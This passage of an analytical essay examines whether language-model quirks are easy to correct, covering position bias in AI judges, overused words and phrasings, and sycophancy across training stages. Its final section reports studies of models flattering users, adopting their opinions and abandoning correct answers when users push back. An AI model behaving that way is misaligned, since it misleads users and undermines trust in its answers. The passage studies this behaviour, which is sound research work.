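This test was hard because the answers were so alike that people sometimes couldn't tell them apart either. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model, it was consistent 98.8% of the time. *Pair Difficulty Matters* also found the bias mostly on close pairs.

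Part of Claude-v1's bias was a response to the names in the prompt, which labelled the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in only 11.2% of pairs and the second in 28.7%.

### Judges in 2025 and 2026

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) calls position bias negligible in current models. The study tested ways of reducing bias in five judges from April to June 2025. It measured position bias as the rate of preferring the first answer minus the rate of preferring the second, and no judge scored above 0.04. But the two answers in each test pair were identical, and the judges could declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues report that the 2023 judges also always called identical answers a tie, although they often changed their verdicts on similar answers when the order was swapped.

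Soumik's other results suggest that order still mattered. One of the corrections runs the judge with the answers in both orders and records a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues published, this raised the share of ties from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Random variation between runs may account for some of the added ties.

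Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They ran each comparison in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had looked unbiased in Soumik's test with identical answers, scored 0.125. The median judge's verdict changed with the order on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in models that have it, so judges that reason first may do better or worse.

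Small scores on this measure of position bias deserve little weight. Without ties, the score can't exceed half the flip rate. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs, which allows at most 0.039, yet it scored 0.057. Ties, or different samples for the two measurements, could explain the excess. The large scores are harder to dismiss. One belongs to Qwen 3 8B, which looks very reliable by another standard. It gave almost the same verdicts every time it saw a comparison again, with a test-retest score of 0.992, because a steady preference for one position is perfectly repeatable.

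Other tasks produce higher figures. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared answers that contained advertising, and swapping the order of the answers made their verdicts inconsistent 31.4% of the time on average. Even the most consistent judge averaged 24.4%. A judge's consistency on one task is also a poor guide to its consistency on another. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 25.3% of JudgeBench pairs, more than three times its rate on MT-Bench.

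### Where order gets in

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which update their representation of each token by mixing in information from other tokens, a step called attention. A *causal mask* lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the second answer's tokens can take in the first answer but not the other way round. *Position encoding* adjusts the mixing according to where the tokens stand, usually so that distant tokens contribute less. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that every other operation treats a token the same wherever it stands. Order can therefore affect a verdict only through these two features, though the design alone doesn't determine which answer will benefit.

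*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified network, consisting only of attention with a causal mask, is biased toward the start of a text. As layers accumulate, every token's content converges on the first token's, whatever the text is about. For example, suppose a text has two tokens and the second always splits its attention evenly between them. The first token can draw only on itself, so it never changes. The second is half made of the first after one layer and three quarters after two. After ten layers, its own share is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The theorem also covers longer texts and uneven attention.

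Position encoding pulls the other way. If it weakens attention by a factor of e^(−m) for each token of distance, then after t layers the most influential token lies roughly this far back:

x* = t / (e^m − 1)

With m at 0.5, that is 15 tokens back after 10 layers and 46 after 30. Deeper networks draw on text further back, while stronger encoding keeps them closer to recent text.

This result falls well short of explaining a judge's verdict. The first token in a judge's prompt belongs to the instructions, not to the first answer. Influence also differs from approval, since drawing more on the first answer may make a judge more likely to reject it. And real transformers carry a copy of each token's earlier representation forward through every layer, which the simplified network doesn't do. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) shows that the collapse onto the first token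 is not inevitable with these copies. It predicts a broad curve of influence, often higher at both ends of the text than in the middle, which matched measurements from real models much better than the older theory did. Like the older theory, it describes influence on the network's output, not preference between answers.

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find a matching item in a list, to test how training data affects the bias. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks still did better with early items, and more layers strengthened the effect. When the match was always first or last, networks with position encoding learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle. So in these small networks, architecture alone can produce the bias, and training data can change it.

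For real judges, we infer the role of training from how much they differ. Zheng and colleagues only suspected that the training data or the left-to-right design caused the bias. But a design that all these models share can't by itself explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same developer, scored 0.002 and 0.125.

### Corrections around the judge

Suppose a judge's true preference for answer A over answer B is 0.4 in log-odds (the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's), and that appearing first adds 0.9 in favor of whichever answer is shown first.

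- With A first, the log-odds are 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, and A wins with probability 0.79.
- With A second, they are 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, and A wins with probability 0.38.

The true preference is the average of 1.3 and −0.5, which is 0.4, and the effect of position is half the difference between them, which is 0.9. A developer who ran only the first order would see 1.3 and couldn't tell this judge from an unbiased one that preferred A by 1.3. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove in general that both orders are necessary and sufficient to separate preference from position. The proof assumes that first place adds the same amount whichever answer has it. If it added 0.9 to A but only 0.5 to B, the average would be 0.6 rather than 0.4.

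Averaging log-odds requires probabilities, which most of the providers that Norman and colleagues used don't release. When only verdicts are available, the usual method is the tie rule from Soumik's experiment, which Zheng and colleagues had earlier recommended as conservative. A judge that always gives its likelier verdict will pick A when A is first and B when B is first. This counts as a tie, so the preference of 0.4 goes undetected. The same happens whenever the judge's preference is weaker than 0.9. If the judge instead samples each verdict according to its probabilities, A wins in both orders 30% of the time, B wins in both 13% of the time, and the remaining 57% are ties.

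Running each comparison once, in a random order, takes less compute. A then wins 58% of the time, close to the 60% that an unbiased judge would give it. Over many comparisons the better answer still wins more often, but any single verdict remains unreliable.

The tie rule can discard many verdicts. In *WARP* (2026), which used it with a panel of judges to evaluate text about a population's opinions, 46% of comparisons ended as ties for Claude Sonnet 4 and as many as 71% for DeepSeek v3.2, although some may have been genuine ties. Soumik tested the rule on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. The rule lowered agreement with the correct verdicts for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points.

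On MT-Bench the rule raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points, but some of that gain may be luck. People called 24% of those comparisons ties, while four of the five judges had called only 3% or 4% ties, so a rule that adds ties will match some of the human ones by chance.

Changing the prompt takes less compute than a second run, but its effects are hard to predict. Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt already included an instruction to avoid position bias. Removing that instruction and a few others lowered GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 62.5%, a difference of two pairs out of 80. Adding three worked examples raised consistency to 77.5%, but the same examples made GPT-3.5 switch from favoring the first answer to favoring the second.

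Soumik concludes that a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and rubric scores makes verdicts steadier, because Claude Sonnet 4's ties under the tie rule fell from 33% to 12%. But even without swapping, asking for step-by-step reasoning had cut its ties from 24% to 4%. Swapping therefore seems to have added eight or nine percentage points of ties with either kind of prompt, so the judge may have changed its verdict after a swap about as often with the new prompt as without it.

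### Corrections inside the judge

Fine-tuning on swapped pairs, a method that the JudgeLM family of judges uses, changes the weights. Each labelled comparison appears in both orders, and the label follows the answer. If the better answer leads by s and first place adds b, the training loss for the two copies is

−log σ(s + b) − log σ(s − b)

The function −log σ is convex, so for any given s this sum is smallest when b is zero. Training therefore discourages any constant bonus for position. Length bias can't be corrected as simply, because answers have to be rewritten before they can swap lengths, whereas their positions can be swapped without changing the text. Norman and colleagues say purpose-trained judges show some promise against position bias. But a low loss on the training comparisons doesn't guarantee that the bias is gone on a new task, and the two flip rates of Llama 3.3 70B show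 how much tasks can differ.

A second approach is to find where a network represents position and erase that information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) did this with reward models that had to recognise the correct answer among several listed options. Every model's accuracy varied with the position of the correct option. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, while the others favoured the first over the last. Erasing the position information reduced the accuracy gap between positions in many cases but didn't close it, and it worked better for some models than for others.

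Wang and colleagues change the model's attention mechanism without any training. Their method, PINE, lets the two answers attend to each other in both directions and keeps the normal order of words within each. It then assigns each answer a new place based on how much attention it receives instead of its place in the prompt. They prove that if the change applies in every layer and attention head, the verdict is the same in both orders, though it may still be wrong. In their tests, accuracy on comparisons of reasoning improved by 8 to 10 points.

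An early version of PINE summed attention over all the tokens of an answer instead of averaging it, so the judge went from favouring a position to favouring long answers. This is another case of bias substitution, though here the designers noticed the problem and fixed it by dividing by the number of tokens.

### Easy to correct in one place, harder in another

Running the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, largely cancels position bias in a comparison of two chatbots. The definition in section 1 then counts the bias as easy to correct, provided a doubled bill and some lost verdicts fall within the limits it sets. But the second run, like the packing in the glass cup, leaves the underlying disposition unchanged, and anyone who runs the judge in only one order still gets the bias.

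Position bias is easy to correct in the evaluation but harder to correct in the judge model itself. Instructions barely changed the bias, worked examples reversed it in one model, and erasing position information removed only part of it. The only guaranteed correction requires rebuilding the attention mechanism in every layer. A developer who reports that "position bias was easy to fix" therefore hasn't yet said anything about the model's dispositions.

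The evaluation is also easy to correct only when there are few answers to compare. Two answers have two possible orders, but five have 120 and ten have more than 3.6 million. A developer can rotate ten answers over ten runs so that each appears once in every position, but this leaves most orders untested.

A defender of the remediability criterion could reply that only changes to the model should count, since the criterion is supposed to sort a model's traits and swapping belongs to the procedure around it. This restriction is reasonable, and is already suggested by the distinction between suppression and removal. But it has to apply to social biases as well, so hiding names from a model that screens job applications would no longer show that its gender bias was easy to correct. The defender would also have to decide whether PINE counts as a change to the model, since it changes how the network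 uses its weights but not the weights themselves. Switching PINE off restores the bias, as with packing, but PINE, unlike packing, works inside the network's computation.

The restriction makes position bias a weaker counterexample. The bias has persisted through several generations of models, but that may be because few people have tried hard to remove it. Developers have little reason to train against it while a second run is good enough, and the loss for swapped pairs suggests that training might work. None of the results above comes from a determined attempt at fine-tuning that failed. If such an attempt succeeded across many tasks without side effects, position bias would move to the "quirk, easy" cell of the table in section 1 and would support the criterion.

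The restriction also makes the criterion much less practical. Running a judge twice takes minutes and needs no special access. Fine-tuning it, erasing part of its representation or altering its attention requires control over the model, which most customers of a commercial judge don't have.

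## Verbal habits and the annotators blamed for them

Overused words are closer to the everyday idea of a quirk than length bias or position bias is. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of the subject, defines a verbal tic as an expression or pattern that keeps recurring although the context gives little reason for it. The famous example is "delve", which ChatGPT used far more often than people do. A synonym would nearly always work as well, so nothing else in the model should depend on the word. The remediability criterion therefore predicts that developers can easily train the habit away.

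### The annotator hypothesis

A popular explanation for ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" is that the habit came from the people who rated its answers. AI companies often outsource that work to countries such as Nigeria and Kenya, where wages are low and many people speak excellent English. Formal Nigerian English has a slightly different vocabulary from American English, and in 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested that annotators might have passed that vocabulary on to the model. The blogger Simon Willison, in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, called this "a pretty solid theory".

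The theory is right only if words like "delve" are more common in the annotators' English than elsewhere, the annotators prefer answers that contain them, and dialect is the reason for that preference.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts, mostly of biomedical papers, for words that became significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. They collected 50 whose rise had no obvious cause, which excluded words like "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. Of the 50 words, 21, including "delves", "underscores" and "surpasses", were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals.

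The 21 words were much rarer in news text, Wikipedia and older scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model was probably not just reproducing a frequency from its training text. Juzek and Ward also didn't find the words to be especially common in any variety of English in the International Corpus of English. This counts against the dialect theory, though the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties, which is a small sample for a rare word.

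Juzek and Ward tested whether the network's architecture was responsible by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with only pretraining and one with further training as a chatbot. They measured how unpredictable abstracts were to each version, as entropy per word. ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly less predictable than human ones to the pretrained version (1.633 against 1.616) but much more predictable to the chatbot version (0.886 against 1.051). The two versions share an architecture, so fine-tuning or preference training probably made the difference. But the result reflects ChatGPT's style as a whole, and these 21 words are only a small part of it.

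### What raters prefer

Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. In the 15 pairs where "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the version without the words about 58% of the time. In the other 15 pairs, they chose it about 48% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

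So participants reacted differently to "delve", but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated the word with AI. If so, the study is a poor guide to the preferences of the annotators who trained ChatGPT before the word became notorious. The choice of abstracts may also have affected the result, because making a model use "surpasses" in a summary where the word doesn't fit makes the summary worse.

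Their next study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), avoided both problems. They had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue the same set of almost 10,000 half-finished abstracts. The first version was only pretrained, and the second had also gone through instruction and preference training. They scored each word by its percentage increase in frequency from the first version to the second, divided by 1,000. They then had the second version write hundreds of abstracts on the same keywords, and paired one full of high-scoring words with one of similar length that had few.

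Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people living in countries of the Global South where English is widely used, nine in ten of them in Africa. After careless participants were dropped, 4,039 ratings remained, and in 52.4% of these the participant favoured the abstract with more of the overused words.

Even a preference as small as 52.4% could matter. It is 0.096 in log-odds, which preference training with β at 0.1 would turn into a factor of 2.6, by the formula in section 1. A developer could also easily overlook it, since they would need about 1,700 independent comparisons before 52.4% was two standard errors from an even split.

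However, the evidence for the preference is weaker than it looks. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the share is above zero when it should test against 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors from an even split, too close to rule out chance by the usual threshold.

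The study also did not test "delve" itself, because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract that contained any of their original 21 words. The result for "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most, was similar to the earlier result for "delve" in India. Participants chose the high-scoring abstract in 46.6% of comparisons where it contained "nuanced" and in 54.5% of the others.

Even if the preference is real, Juzek and Ward leave open whether it comes from the raters' dialect, their age or the task. People who skim unfamiliar text may take scholarly-sounding words as a sign of quality wherever they live. Showing the same pairs to raters in Ohio would help settle this, but the study had no such comparison group.

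### Llama before and after Nigerian annotators lost access

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for the influence of Nigerian annotators in the models' own writing. In March 2024 Scale AI, a company that supplies annotation to AI developers, blocked Nigerian workers from its platform. Meta had released LLaMA 2 eight months earlier, and LLaMA 3.1 followed four months later. If Nigerians helped train LLaMA 2 but not LLaMA 3.1, LLaMA 2 should write more like Nigerians than LLaMA 3.1 does.

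Chooi had the pretrained and chat versions of both models answer standard test questions, then compared the frequencies of word pairs in their answers with those in collections of Nigerian and American English. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two frequency distributions P and Q with average M, it is

d(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no word pair in common.

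| | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, pretrained | 0.6913 | 0.7062 |
| LLaMA 2, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 |
| LLaMA 3.1, pretrained | 0.6915 | 0.7064 |
| LLaMA 3.1, chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 |

Chooi subtracts the Nigerian distance from the American one and measures how chat training changes the difference. The difference rises by 0.0033 for LLaMA 2 and falls by 0.0016 for LLaMA 3.1, which Chooi interprets as LLaMA 2 moving towards Nigerian English and LLaMA 3.1 moving away from it. But the table shows both models moving away from both varieties. LLaMA 2 moved less far from the Nigerian texts than from the American ones.

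Differences of a few thousandths may be noise, and Chooi reports no significance test for them. Even the pretrained models, which no annotator had rated, were closer to the Nigerian collection, so the measure may partly reflect the kinds of text in the two collections. Meta's use of Scale AI's Nigerian workers is also an inference. The two models differ in size and in other parts of their training as well.

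The study's best evidence concerns contractions. After chat training, LLaMA 2 leaned towards "it is" and "is not" where LLaMA 3.1 leaned towards "it's", and formal Nigerian English avoids contractions. The counts for "delve" are tiny. Word pairs containing it appear seven times in answers from LLaMA 2's chat version and twelve times in a similar amount of text from LLaMA 3.1's. If anything, this is the opposite of what the theory predicts. "Delve" was four times as frequent in the Nigerian collection as in the American one, but that figure rests on five word pairs. Those five may come from only three uses, because a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two pairs.

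Preference training remains a plausible cause of overused words, but the role of Nigerian or Kenyan English is still a guess. If the annotators' dialect is responsible, a company could counter the habit by hiring a wider mix of annotators. That wouldn't help if the task itself makes people favour impressive words, because new annotators would favour them too.

### The goblins

One verbal habit has a much better documented history. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

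ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins began, as far as OpenAI can tell, with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

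With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of these, Nerdy, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, Nerdy used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had instructed Nerdy to use playful language, which explains some of the difference.

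The rest came from training. OpenAI compared answers to the same problem with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without them. During training, mentions without the instructions had risen by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which training rewards some playful answers that happen to contain goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the habit by imitating them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon"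 as other tic words, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired its Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Users spotted the instruction before OpenAI explained it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026).

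The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, just as packing keeps the glass cup from breaking but leaves it fragile. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

The developers' correction in training never reached GPT-5.5, so its mentions of goblins are neither a relapse nor evidence that the correction fails. They do show that switching off the setting where a habit started isn't enough to remove it once the model's own answers have spread it to the training data.

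A simple model shows why OpenAI needed both the change to the reward and the filter. Let p be the small share of training examples that contain the tic, f the fraction of those that a filter removes, and r the factor by which the reward multiplies the habit during training. The share in the next generation's data is then roughly

p(next) = r × (1 − f) × p

With no filter and no reward for goblins, r is 1 and f is 0, so each model imitates the last and the habit neither grows nor fades. If the reward stayed and r were 2.75, the size of the rise after GPT-5.1, a filter would have to catch about 64% of the examples to stop the growth. With the reward gone, a filter that catches 90% cuts the habit to a tenth in one generation. These figures depend on developers reusing answers at a constant rate and on the filter recognising every form of the habit, including mentions of pigeons, which a filter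 for "goblin" would miss.

OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the fixes, so it doesn't show whether the habit disappeared, shrank or shifted to an animal that nobody had listed.

Filtering is harder still when people pick up a model's habits. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes a study led by Hiromu Yakura, which found that "delve", "meticulous" and similar words became more common in conversational podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. If speakers learned these words from ChatGPT, a developer who kept only human language would still end up with some of the model's habits in the data. Juzek warns in the same article that the cause is hard to prove, since the words may have been spreading anyway.

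### Whether the habits have faded

The evidence that "delve" has declined comes from published writing. Geng and Trotta (2025) found that some words associated with ChatGPT later became less common in papers on the preprint server arXiv while others kept rising, as summarised in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026). Authors who have learned to delete "delve" could cause that decline even if the models had not changed. Juzek and Ward's 2024 study found similar overuse in versions of GPT-4, but this is weak evidence about models released since.

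Studies of the em dash have a similar limitation. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that em dashes have become more common in medical preprints, and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports the same for US politicians' press releases, but both measure published documents. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) tested twelve models directly. When told to avoid markdown, the plain-text code for headings, bullets and bold type, the models dropped nearly all of it but kept their em dashes. Some still used them even when told not to. Meta's Llama models produced none in the first place, so the habit isn't inevitable in a language model. But these tests measure how well models follow an instruction, and can't show whether em dashes are becoming rarer from one generation of models to the next.

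There are much better measurements of contrasts such as "not X but Y" and "X rather than Y", and this habit has grown. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three OpenAI models write research papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 papers published in 2019, then revise them in response to a review. The table gives uses per 1,000 words.

| Writer | "rather than", draft | "rather than", revised | "X, not Y", draft | "X, not Y", revised |
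|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | | 0.04 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.98 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 1.84 | 1.23 | 1.77 |

GPT-4o, from 2024, used "rather than" about as often as the original authors. The two 2026 OpenAI models used it at least 14 times as often, and in every paper. Three recent Claude models from Anthropic used it in nearly every paper, but less often than the 2026 models. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite an industry study of web articles that found GPT-6 Astra used such corrective phrasing about 12 times as often as humans.

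When GPT-6-sol revised its papers, "rather than" became slightly rarer and "X, not Y" became much more common. This only loosely resembles the imaginary assistant in section 1 that replaced "tapestry" with "interwoven threads", because GPT-6-sol seldom replaced a deleted "rather than" with another contrast in the same sentence.

The pattern also appears in Mandarin. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, found that five commercial models used the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" at 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate. Most of the smaller open models they tested used it less often than people.

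The two studies differ on where in training the habit arises. In Mandarin, Peng and colleagues saw the construction become more frequent after supervised fine-tuning in all five open model families, and again after preference training in the two families where they could check. One of those two was Tülu 3, but in its English papers Zamaraeva and colleagues found no increase in "rather than" after preference training. Both studies found the construction more often in the preferred answers of public preference data, some of it rated by people and some by language models. If both kinds of rater reward it, the dialect of one group of annotators can't be the whole explanation.

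### Hard to notice, hard to remove, or not worth the trouble

None of this shows that developers tried and failed to train away "not X but Y". A habit can persist for years because nobody notices it, nobody thinks it worth correcting, or attempts to correct it fail. Only failed attempts are evidence against the claim that quirks are easy to train away.

The main difficulty with the goblins was noticing them. One mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless, and the mentions did not lower any standard test score. If a word appears in one answer in 10,000 and then becomes 175% more common, someone who reads 1,000 answers will probably still not see it. A company can count words over millions of answers, but only once someone has suggested which words to count.

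Contrasts are hard to notice for a different reason. Zamaraeva and colleagues had two researchers label uses of "rather than" without knowing where they came from. Each researcher found about one in ten of the uses from 2026 papers annoying, and the two seldom agreed on which. Yet each found at least one annoying use in about half of those papers. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that preference training can't capture this annoyance, because a rater who sees one answer at a time rewards a careful-sounding contrast and never reads the forty others that make it tiresome.

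"Delve" looks more like a habit that was hardly worth correcting. It does little harm, and Juzek and Ward point out that whether it's even a fault depends on whose taste the model should follow. A later section discusses how far effort explains the general pattern.

The em dashes that survived a direct ban may be one of the habits that are hard to remove, at least by instruction. Freeburg explains them as a remnant of markdown, which models learn from training text full of it. If so, the dash is less arbitrary than it looks, because it is tied to a skill that developers want to keep.

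Contrasts are a stronger candidate, because they are often useful. If a user has already replaced a computer's processor without any improvement, the words "and not the processor" are informative in an answer that blames the disk. Peng and colleagues sorted 307 uses from the commercial models by whether the context called for the contrast. They classed 45.9% as useful, 52.8% as correct but unneeded, and only four uses as wrong. A word filter could remove most mentions of goblins, but a similar filter for contrasts would delete nearly as many useful sentences as unneeded ones.

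A better correction would have to reward the contrast only where the context calls for it, and current model judges don't seem able to distinguish those cases. Peng and colleagues had two judges compare answers with and without the rejected half of the contrast. Claude Sonnet 5.5 clearly preferred the answers that kept it, and GPT-6.1-sol slightly preferred them. Both preferences were about as strong when nothing in the context had raised the rejected idea, so a developer who used either judge to train the habit away would be rewarding it.

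## Sycophancy and attempts to train it out

Sycophancy persists despite attempts to correct it. Researchers have published corrections since 2023, and in the documents that describe how their models should behave, OpenAI and Anthropic both treat it as a fault. This makes it a fairer test of the remediability criterion than contrasts such as "not X but Y", which developers may never have tried to remove. But researchers use "sycophancy" for several habits, and a correction for one may not fix the others.

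### Several habits with one name

A sycophantic model might side with a user who mentions that she supports rent control before asking whether it works. It might withdraw a correct answer when a user replies "Are you sure?", call a user's dull poem brilliant, or tell a user who admits to reading his sister's diary that he did what was right for him.

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. The table gives the number of papers on each type, with some papers counted more than once.

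| | Checkable claims | Opinions and values | Abilities and character | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| **Implicit** | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

The withdrawn answer belongs in the first column, rent control in the second and the poem in the third. The diary is harder to place because Ye and colleagues discuss approval of a user's conduct together with validation of feelings, but such approval could equally count as adopting the user's moral opinion.

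These distinctions change which models look sycophantic. SycEval, a benchmark that challenges a model's factual answers with rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, which scores open-ended advice for traits such as emotional validation and reluctance to give direct guidance, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. Ye and colleagues also cite Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), who found that agreement and praise have separate representations inside a model and that researchers can adjust one without changing the other. Agreement and praise may therefore be two dispositions that could differ in how easy they are to correct.

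Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts. Nearly all (94.3%) called sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed a good deal about which behaviours qualify. They agreed much more about the cause, with 88.7% blaming preference training.

### Where in training it starts

Intuitively, preference training should make a model sycophantic, because people like agreement and the model learns from their choices. Testing this requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers saved at successive stages of training and released.

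Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. They asked each question once by itself and once with a line such as "I think the answer is B" in front, where B was wrong, and read off the probability that the model gave to each letter. Two quantities come out of this:

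gap = log( P(model's own answer) / P(suggested answer) ), with no suggestion

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. For example, a model that has only been pretrained might have a gap of 1 and switch when a suggestion pushes it by 1.5. If further training raises the gap to 5 and the push to 3, the model no longer switches, and a researcher counting switches would report that training had reduced sycophancy, even though the suggestion now moves the model twice as far. Yao and colleagues found that later training did widen the gap, by a factor of about two to twenty, so switch counts are a poor measure of how strongly a user's suggestion affects a model.

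Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in its prompt, as measured by push. A professor's claim moved it further than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons between speakers and wordings, and in 196 of 200 cases the same one had more effect on both the pretrained model and the finished model trained from it. Some of the push isn't deference, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

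When the user instead objected after an answer, writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three pretrained models that Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their correct answers. They gave up 20% or fewer at nearly every level of certainty. The finished models gave up more than half of the correct answers they were unsure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most certain of. This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then weakened it in the Tülu 3 models and strengthened it in OLMo 2.

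In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) also doubt that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three families of open models on three benchmarks: SycEval's rebuttals, a set of questions that follow a statement of the user's opinions, and ELEPHANT's social advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference training.

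| | Rebuttals | Stated opinions | Social advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterward.

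The two studies seem to disagree about rebuttals, since Yang and colleagues find that pretrained models yield most and Yao and colleagues find that they hardly yield. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the user says. SycEval's rebuttals escalate from simple disagreement to justifications and citations, while "Are you sure?" contains no argument. Both studies include the pretrained model Llama 3.1, because Tülu 3 starts from it. It abandoned at most 20% of its answers after the bare objection, about half when the user named another answer, and 59% after the rebuttals. The questions differed too, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they rise with the amount of content in the user's message.

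Instability may account for more of the apparent sycophancy. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) wrote the model's first answer, a verdict on whether an action was morally wrong, and compared how the model responded to an opposing opinion and to a neutral remark from the user. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B had a 46% chance of reversing the verdict after the user wrote only "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening". A test that counts every change from a right answer to a wrong one as sycophancy would include such reversals, even though the user applied no pressure.

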